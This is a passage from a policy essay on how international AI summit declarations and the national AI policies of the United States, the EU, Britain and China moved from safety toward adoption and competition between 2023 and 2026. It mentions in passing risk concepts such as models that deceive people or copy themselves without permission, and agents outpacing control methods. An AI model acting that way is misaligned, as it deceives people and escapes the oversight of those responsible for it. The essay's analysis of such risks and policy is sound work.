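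On safety, they praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", the reliability of the information people receive. They didn't mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. This omission is better evidence of weakening than a change of tone, because the thresholds were a specific piece of work with a deadline.

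The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. Baroness Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the text but did not sign because it found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

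Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, questioned this explanation. He said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, as quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*.

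Britain's explanation is less convincing because a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is vaguer about global governance than the Paris statement and contains little more about security. The United States, which had not endorsed the Paris statement, endorsed New Delhi too. Britain may have followed the United States both times, or it may have decided that its refusal in Paris had achieved nothing.

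The United States declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. According to CSIS, the United States reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. But he added that this didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

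When Britain and the United States declined to sign the statement, Britain asked for more substance, while the reported American objections were to things already in the text. CEPA combines these positions into a single complaint that the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security. The statement contained no safety rules, so they can't have been the reason the United States refused. Vance's speech is therefore better evidence of American reluctance to accept limits than the refusal to sign is.

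### Prosperity in Canada

Four months after Paris, both governments agreed to a text with even less on safety. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity at a summit in Canada in June 2025. They promised to adopt AI faster in public services and launched a roadmap to help small and medium-sized businesses use it. They also told ministers to produce a workplan on AI and energy by the end of the year and offered developing countries help with infrastructure and skills.

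Most of these were promises to help people use AI sooner. The only "risk" in the statement is that developing countries might miss out on the technology. The leaders said they wanted AI that "mitigates negative externalities", but they didn't name any harm a frontier model could do to outsiders. Two of the four uses of the phrase concern energy.

### Why so many countries could sign in New Delhi

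India hosted the fourth AI summit in February 2026. The Indian government counted 88 countries and organisations as signatories to the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February, then 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The often-quoted total of 91 countries is slightly wrong because that count included organisations. The official list of the AI Impact Summit (2026) now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

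The signatories include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and Cuba. Governments that disagree about so much could sign because the declaration requires nothing of them. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times. In six places the signatories "take note" of a charter, platform or playbook, which in diplomacy means acknowledging a document without necessarily endorsing it. They also promised to respect national sovereignty. As CEPA notes, the declaration creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

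India also avoided the topics that had reportedly bothered Washington in Paris. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the United Nations, gender equality or diversity, which all appear in the Paris statement. It also omits the warning against market concentration. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, calls this a significant gap, since a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and expertise needed to build frontier models.

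The signatories' main promises concern access. They recognised the importance of affordable AI resources and welcomed ways to spread successful uses of AI between countries. In the section on "secure and trusted" AI, they recommended industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that leave room for innovation.

In New Delhi, companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their AI systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultures. Neither promise deals with catastrophic risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about such risks, nevertheless told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed loss of control and national security "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome.

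The American delegation wouldn't have welcomed much more. In his speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI and instead encouraged countries to build their own AI services on American technology.

### Counting "safety" and "risk"

The change is easy to see in the official texts. These counts leave out titles and include compounds such as "risk-based".

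| Text | Signatories | "Safety" | "Risk" or "risks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 12 | 18 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 21 | 22 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries and two regional bodies | 4 | 1 |
| G7, June 2025 | The seven members | 0 | 1 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries and two organisations | 0 | 0 |

Differences in length don't explain the fall in how often the texts use "safety" and "risk". The New Delhi declaration is about four fifths as long as Bletchley's, so at Bletchley's rate it would use "safety" about ten times and "risk" about fourteen. The G7 statement, with its annex, is longer than Bletchley's.

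The word "growth" didn't replace them. It appears twice in the Bletchley text and twice in the New Delhi text. "Access" appears seven times in the New Delhi text, but in the Bletchley text it appears only as part of "accessibility". A country that wants affordable AI for its schools and farms may not be competing with anyone, so it would be wrong to read the whole change as evidence of a race.

Word counts have other flaws too. Seoul's total for "safety" includes a section heading and a reference to "social safety nets". Governments can also discuss a danger under another name, and several now prefer "security". But even allowing for different wording, the Paris statement does not include the thresholds from Seoul, and the New Delhi declaration does not warn of catastrophic harm.

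### The summer of 2026

When the G7 leaders met again in June 2026, at Évian in France, they returned to safety, but more narrowly. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that one of the nine declarations from Évian called for a safer internet for children. The leaders wanted companies to build safety into their products, make chatbots age-appropriate and help stop AI-generated images of child abuse. Rules like these may have been easier to agree on because they hardly slow the training of frontier models.

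France also invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a working lunch with the leaders. Apart from child safety, the AI discussions focused on supply chains, infrastructure and ways to share information about incidents.

Three weeks later, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva and invited all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

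Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computers, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Governments' preference for it may not mean that they favor the adoption race over safety, because most of them are not racing to develop frontier AI. The United States holds about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to the UN's new scientific panel. A country with almost no computing power may put computers and training first because it lacks them. It also needs trained people before it can test a model or enforce a rule, so some capacity-building is safety work. A government that ranked safety second may still care about it a great deal.

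At the Dialogue, the American representative spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

The scientific panel has 40 members and two chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. According to its first report, governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind.

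The chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. Their decision may help the United States and China accept the panel's findings, but it leaves governments to work out any limits themselves. They have little time set aside for this at the UN, since the panel has a three-year term and the Dialogue's current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

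### Two rival clubs

The United States and China each built up their own group of partner countries that same summer. In late June, the United States hosted the second summit of Pax Silica, an alliance formed to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours growth. Pax Silica itself gained ten partners, including the EU and Germany, for a total of 24. India had joined in February, on the sidelines of its own summit.

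China wants to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation. China also published an action plan on AI cooperation that covers eight areas, including security governance.

An organisation with staff and regular meetings could eventually do more than a declaration, but agreeing to create one doesn't limit what anyone builds.

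The two groups compete for other countries' business and loyalty. If one offers chips and training with few safety conditions, the other has little reason to attach strict ones. This would be a race to the bottom, but nobody has yet shown that it is happening. A country with offers from both groups can also ask for better terms. Some may ask for protection against a supplier that withdraws its models. In New Delhi, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, which would benefit from demand for such protection, argued that every government and hospital using AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button".

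### Whether competition thinned the texts

Large groups usually agree on less than small ones, so wider membership probably explains part of why the New Delhi declaration was weaker than earlier ones. But 26 of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye, also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Those 26 could have issued a stronger statement among themselves at that summit but did not.

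The G7 offers a better test because its membership stayed the same, so new members can't explain a change in its statements. In 2023 its leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), the code covers testing for biological threats and the risk of models that replicate themselves. Two years later, the G7 published a statement without the word "safety".

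The host's aims are another possible cause. France wanted investment. India wanted both investment and wider access to AI, and its electronics minister said he expected more than $200 billion in investment over two years. Competition for investment is part of the adoption race, so the host's aims cannot always be separated from competition as a cause.

The G7 Research Group, based in Toronto, classified 21 of the G7's 24 AI commitments from 2018 as dealing with risks. It counted 47 AI commitments in 2025 and found that the emphasis had moved away from risks. Canada hosted the G7 and Donald Trump was the American president in both years, so something else must have contributed to the shift. That could be the arrival of ChatGPT and the money that followed it, or a change in what the two governments wanted.

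This comparison depends on whether one reads the older text as cautious, and readers evidently disagree about that. A third of the 2018 commitments promoted gender equality, and Kraus thinks the G7's early statements on AI were mostly about its benefits.

Kraus names the Trump administration as the chief cause of the change, and the timing fits. The largest drop in the word counts came between Seoul and Paris, and Trump returned to office weeks before the Paris summit. Other governments may also have avoided the subject because they were already arguing with him about tariffs and defence. But France had started planning its summit before the American election, and the United States didn't sign the final statement.

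France's earlier conduct provides more direct evidence of competition. In late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose AI models, arguing for self-regulation so that European companies could take part in "the global race of AI". Eighteen months earlier, France had proposed extending the EU's law to such models. Mistral was founded in between, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that high compliance costs could kill the company.

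In 2025, NATO published a summary of a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need for them. The alliance wanted to "win the technology adoption race" and accepted that rapid adoption would involve "some acquisition and procedural risks". These are mainly risks of buying the wrong equipment or skipping bureaucratic steps, which are very different from the risk of losing control of an AI. But the plan shows governments explicitly accepting more risk to move faster than their rivals.

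Competition for investment and adoption probably helped change what governments wrote about. The case that it prevented a binding safety agreement is much weaker. Governments didn't sign one at Bletchley in 2023 either, even though safety was the purpose of that meeting, and the United States and China were already rivals then.

### Work that moved to the institutes

A declaration can also cover safety more briefly because specialists have taken over the work. At the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). In a separate declaration, published by the UK government, they promised to support AI safety institutes and build networks between them. The United States announced an international network of institutes that autumn.

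Much of this work continued after Paris. Kraus reported in August 2025 that several institutes were testing models together and that the British and Canadian institutes had signed a memorandum on cooperation. Institute staff can discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities regardless of what their countries' leaders think of multilateralism. They can also do this privately, which matters when the results might help someone build a weapon.

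The change in politics also affected the institutes. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. This may have had little effect on its work on catastrophic risks, and could even have freed more staff for it. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of the center's new tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which makes it harder for others to write common rules with it.

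Moving technical work to the institutes can explain why a declaration contains little about testing methods, but not why governments stopped setting goals for that work. An institute can measure whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but ministers have to decide how much help is acceptable.

Governments have kept cooperating in other ways too:

- Britain continued to back the *International AI Safety Report*, and researchers agreed a list of priorities called the Singapore Consensus.
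- International standards bodies worked on guidance for testing AI systems by trying to make them misbehave.
- Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI in 2025, alongside the on-and-off talks between Washington and Beijing.
- The G7 updated its reporting system for companies that follow the Hiroshima code in May 2026, although the leaders left it out of their texts at Évian a month later.

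There is also a binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in the autumn of 2024. The United States was among the first to sign, but it had sought exemptions for private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. A legally binding treaty can therefore have less effect on the frontier race than one might expect.

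### From Seoul to Geneva

In November 2026, the British prime minister called for a global pact on human control of AI, which would return to the concerns raised at Bletchley. To become a common rule, the pact would need to define control in a way that inspectors could check and set consequences for countries that broke the pact. Ministers at Seoul had begun to define control in 2024 by describing models that deceive people or copy themselves without permission.

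Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028. CEPA expects countries that can offer computing power, training and finance to shape the agenda. But Switzerland could also take up the unfinished work from the Seoul summit and ask governments how dangerous a model has to be before nobody should release it.

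## What the United States, the European Union, Britain and China changed at home

Unlike summit declarations, national laws bind the companies that operate under them. If competition weakens safety, one would expect governments to have loosened their AI laws, or dropped plans for new ones, as the race grew closer. Several have done so since 2025, but their reasons are harder to establish, because ministers often cite a foreign rival when party politics or lobbying would have led them to the same decision.

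### Washington drops its reporting rules

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests on those models. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to find and undo other policies based on Biden's order. The new order's stated aim was to sustain "America's global AI dominance".

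In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan called *Winning the Race*. It contained more than 90 proposals, such as faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. Some were about safety, including research on how to control AI systems, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA.

The plan's title shows the official reason. But Republicans had already promised in their 2024 election platform to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. A Republican president would probably have revoked it even if China had no AI industry.

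### Ninety days or thirty

On 21 May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of a new order on frontier models a few hours beforehand. He said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). According to TechTarget (2026), the draft gave the government 90 days of access to new models before their release. The version he signed on 2 June, Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

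In this case a president weakened a specific safety measure within two weeks and gave the race as his reason, but he may have had another. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), notes reports that he cancelled after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Sacks had long opposed AI regulation, so the president might have weakened the draft even without a foreign rival.

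The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three steps:

1. Officials use classified tests to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
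3. The developer of such a model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".

The 30 days therefore end before the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. But a developer can refuse to take part, and the order forbids using this process to create a compulsory licence.

Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't specify what officials should evaluate during the 30 days. The order also gives only a consulting role to NIST, the standards agency whose AI centre already had testing agreements with five developers.

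Order 14409 is weaker than the reported draft but stronger than what came before it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The administration dislikes regulation but issued the order because AI models are getting better at hacking computers. Competition may explain why the order is so limited.

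Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer that restricts military uses of its model for safety reasons could now lose government business, regardless of what its foreign rivals do.

### The administration's case for speed

In September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, reporters asked Trump whether he agreed. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", the Associated Press reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some safety measures but said losing America's lead would threaten national security. Later that month, Trump refused to put the "brakes" on AI.

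The administration argues that if China would build the most powerful systems anyway, an American slowdown wouldn't remove the danger and would only give an authoritarian government control of those systems. Trump also argues that winning would help the country deal with AI's risks, presumably because the leading country would have the best tools and the most influence over everyone else's rules.

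Speed can also help defenders. Hospitals and banks need strong models to find weaknesses in their software before criminals do, and Order 14409 directs officials to help them get such models. Voluntary cooperation can start sooner than a law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The White House accord follows this approach, and its signatories want its independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

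These are serious arguments against a long pause by one country. They are weaker against rules that delay a developer by only a few days, such as a duty to report accidents or publish a safety plan, because China can't gain much in that time.

The administration's chip policy also raises doubts about how much it values staying ahead. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of them had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Supporters of the sales say they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Still, a government that cared above all about its lead would be expected to withhold computing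 power from its main rival, so commercial interests probably matter too.

### The campaign against state laws

American states have passed their own AI laws, and Republican leaders in Washington have tried several times to override them. In 2025 they proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that supporters of the ban warned the United States would lose the race to China without it.

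In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed by then and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, voted to remove it. But fear of China was not enough to persuade Congress, and a second attempt failed that December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits that defeat to a coalition that included child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left.

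Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

According to Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*, the usual argument is that differing state rules slow American companies and so give China an advantage. But one set of rules would save companies money even if China had no AI industry. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues that inconsistent state laws are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

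The CCIA, a tech trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some 94 percent of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output.

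The industry has also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups, says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) lists Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the network's largest donors. Industry lobbying can explain the campaign against state laws about as well as foreign competition can.

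### States that regulated anyway

State legislatures considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by the CCIA's count. Most did not concern frontier models, but a few of the most important laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 did.

| State | What happened |
|---|---|
| California | Passed a law in 2025 on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers at frontier developers |
| New York | Passed the RAISE Act in 2025, with similar duties and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents |
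| Illinois | Passed a law on audits |
| Connecticut | Passed a broad AI law in 2026, although the CCIA asked the governor for a veto |
| Colorado | Replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026 |
| Utah | Considered a frontier AI bill in 2026, which failed in the state senate |

Competition for AI companies has not stopped California from regulating them, even though it has more to lose than any other state if they leave. Its law on frontier AI applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. California also passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025.

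California's frontier AI law is milder than a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He argued that the bill regulated models by size alone and could hold back innovation. New York's governor also signed a weaker RAISE Act than the one the legislature had passed, with much lower fines and no ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Economic worries may therefore have weakened these laws without preventing them.

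The White House told the Utah senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah AI bill that had cleared a state House committee without dissent. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, then won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

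Colorado rewrote its AI law while facing lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The replacement relies on notices to the public and drops many safety and testing requirements, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it, and the state had already postponed it once after businesses complained.

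### What the midterms changed

In November 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

Democrats still can't pass AI laws over Trump's objections. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On the December count, they are 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. They would also need four Republican senators to get most bills past a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end.

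The election also left the president's existing policies in place. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) lists the task force that sues states and the voluntary framework for frontier models among the policies he keeps.

The biggest change is that Congress is now much less likely to override state AI laws, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia said of a similar proposal that "three years is a lifetime in AI." The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have blocked new state duties on developers covering risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.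 After the election, Trahan published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes.

Democrats also plan to propose independent tests of advanced models and clearer liability for the companies that make them, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could win enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defence budget.

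What voters wanted is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. But the question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on frontier models. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that the only ballot measures close to the subject of AI concerned data centres, and that 21 of the successful ones were in Ohio.

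Neither party has abandoned the aim of leading the world in AI. Members of a new cross-party group in the House want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. After the election, Trump promised to work with states that want to become "RICH" from AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. His argument differs from the one about leadership because it favors developing AI quickly whether or not anyone else does.

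### Europe postpones its rules for users

The European Union has the broadest AI law of the four. The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU completed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that postponed most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

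Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, did much to shape the economic case for loosening European regulation. In *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission, he argued that Europe had largely missed the digital revolution and risked missing AI too. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 digital market regulators across the member countries. A year later, he called for a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

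Draghi also blamed expensive energy, scarce investment and a market still divided along national lines. His report therefore doesn't show how much faster Europe would grow with a weaker AI Act.

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the bodies writing detailed technical standards for the high-risk rules had fallen behind schedule. Companies can show that they meet the rules by following these standards. Several countries had also been slow to choose their regulators. Even a government with no interest in competition might have postponed rules that companies didn't yet know how to follow.

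But competition also contributed to the delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay so that Europe could keep up in AI. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to relax its rules for American technology companies. The EU needed some delay because the standards were missing, but pressure from business and Washington may help explain why it delayed the rules instead of hurrying the standards.

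The EU did not postpone its rules for the most powerful models. Developers of these models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce this. It can demand information, restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Tanner and colleagues note that transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people when they are talking to a machine, also took effect in August 2026.

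The EU therefore loosened the rules that affect the adoption race and kept the ones that affect the frontier race. This fits its economic interests, because thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers would have had to follow the high-risk rules. It is easier for the EU to be strict with frontier developers, since nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

### Britain's missing bill

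Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government repeated the plan that July but has not introduced a bill. In January 2025 it instead published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, with 50 recommendations for growth, including special zones for data centres and a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030.

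Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said Britain had to move fast to "win the global race". A month later, the government renamed its AI safety institute, and the United States soon renamed its own. The American institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The new names reflect what the two governments want to emphasise, but they are not evidence of how well the institutes' staff test models.

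Several things besides competition could have delayed the British bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put it off partly to stay close to the Trump administration. Ministers were also dealing with a dispute over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work without permission.

The institute's success may be another reason. Leading developers already let it test their models voluntarily, so a law would benefit Britain less than it would a country with no access. A law could even do harm if a developer responded by releasing its models late in Britain, or not at all. But a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it when it is in a hurry.

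Britain has still passed AI laws that don't affect the race to build the most advanced systems. In 2025, for example, Parliament made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent.

### China promotes AI and regulates it

China has the most ambitious adoption targets of the four. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 covers industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but doesn't specify how officials will measure this.

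China also has binding rules that the United States lacks at the national level. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register any service that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment for it. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. A national technical standard lists 31 risks to check for, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that threatens the state.

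China competes hard in AI and still makes companies get approval before they release a product. But most of the approval rules protect the Communist Party's control over information, which the party would want even without a foreign rival. They deal much less with the risk of an AI escaping human control. China's example is therefore weak evidence that governments will accept burdensome rules against catastrophic risks during a race.

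Economic aims also softened China's AI rules. A draft from April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version calls for effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempts research and internal business tools. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that the rules are "strategically lenient" to avoid holding back China's companies in the global race. China's slow economy and anxious private investors could also explain the leniency. Officials seldom give competition as the reason, and China publicly rejects the idea that AI governance is a contest, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

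### Why some rules spread and others collapse

Economists and lawyers have studied competition between regulators for decades, and they have found that it can push standards up as well as down.

American company law is the classic example of a race to the bottom. A business can register in Delaware without moving its offices or giving up any customers, so states have competed to offer managers attractive rules. William Cary, a former head of the US financial regulator, argued in 1974 that this competition left shareholders poorly protected. His critics replied that investors pay less for shares in badly governed companies, which gives states a reason to write good laws.

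The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Car makers couldn't escape the limits by moving their factories, because the rules applied to any car they sold in the state. Other states copied California, and companies that already met the standard had a reason to support its spread. Vogel called this the California effect.

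Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, found a similar pattern in EU rules on subjects such as privacy and chemicals, and named it the Brussels effect. In her account, a government's rules spread abroad under five conditions:

- It has a large market.
- It has the expertise and power to enforce its rules.
- It chooses strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
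- Making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making different versions.

AI meets most of these conditions in Europe and California. The last one depends on whether developers must spend money or time to comply with a rule. Suppose a developer makes $1 billion a year in profit, $150 million of it from Europe, and a European rule requires a safety test that costs $50 million. The developer will pay for the test because leaving Europe would cost more, and it can use the results everywhere.

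Suppose the test also takes two months, and delaying the release worldwide for that long would lose the developer $200 million in sales to rivals. The developer can instead delay only the European release, which would cost it two months of European profit, or $25 million. People outside Europe would then get a model that hasn't finished the test. Rules that require documents and one-off spending should therefore spread more easily than rules that require developers to wait, as pacing does.

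The evidence from AI so far fits this pattern. Most leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers both the Californian and the European rules. These rules mainly require developers to assess risks, write down procedures and report incidents.

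Lawmakers have also copied each other. The bill in Utah and the FRONTIER Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, as do California's law and Biden's revoked order. New York's RAISE Act was moved closer to California's law before the governor signed it, which made it weaker than the version the legislature had voted for. Copying a common standard can therefore weaken a strict state's rules as well as strengthen those of other states.

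South Korea followed the EU's example in regulating risky uses of AI, and the EU then delayed most of its own high-risk duties. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, 23 months before those duties will, though South Korea promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

A race to the bottom may also be hard to see in the text of laws. Davies and Vadlamannati, in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013), studied 135 countries from 1985 to 2002. Countries tended to weaken protection for workers when others did, and the effect was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves. Most AI laws are too new for a similar comparison. California's frontier law has been in force only since January 2026, and New York's starts a year later.

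### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks deregulating to win is self-defeating. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should remove safety rules to get ahead and deal with the dangers afterwards. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that the lead will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that the lead improves national security more than removing the rules damages it.

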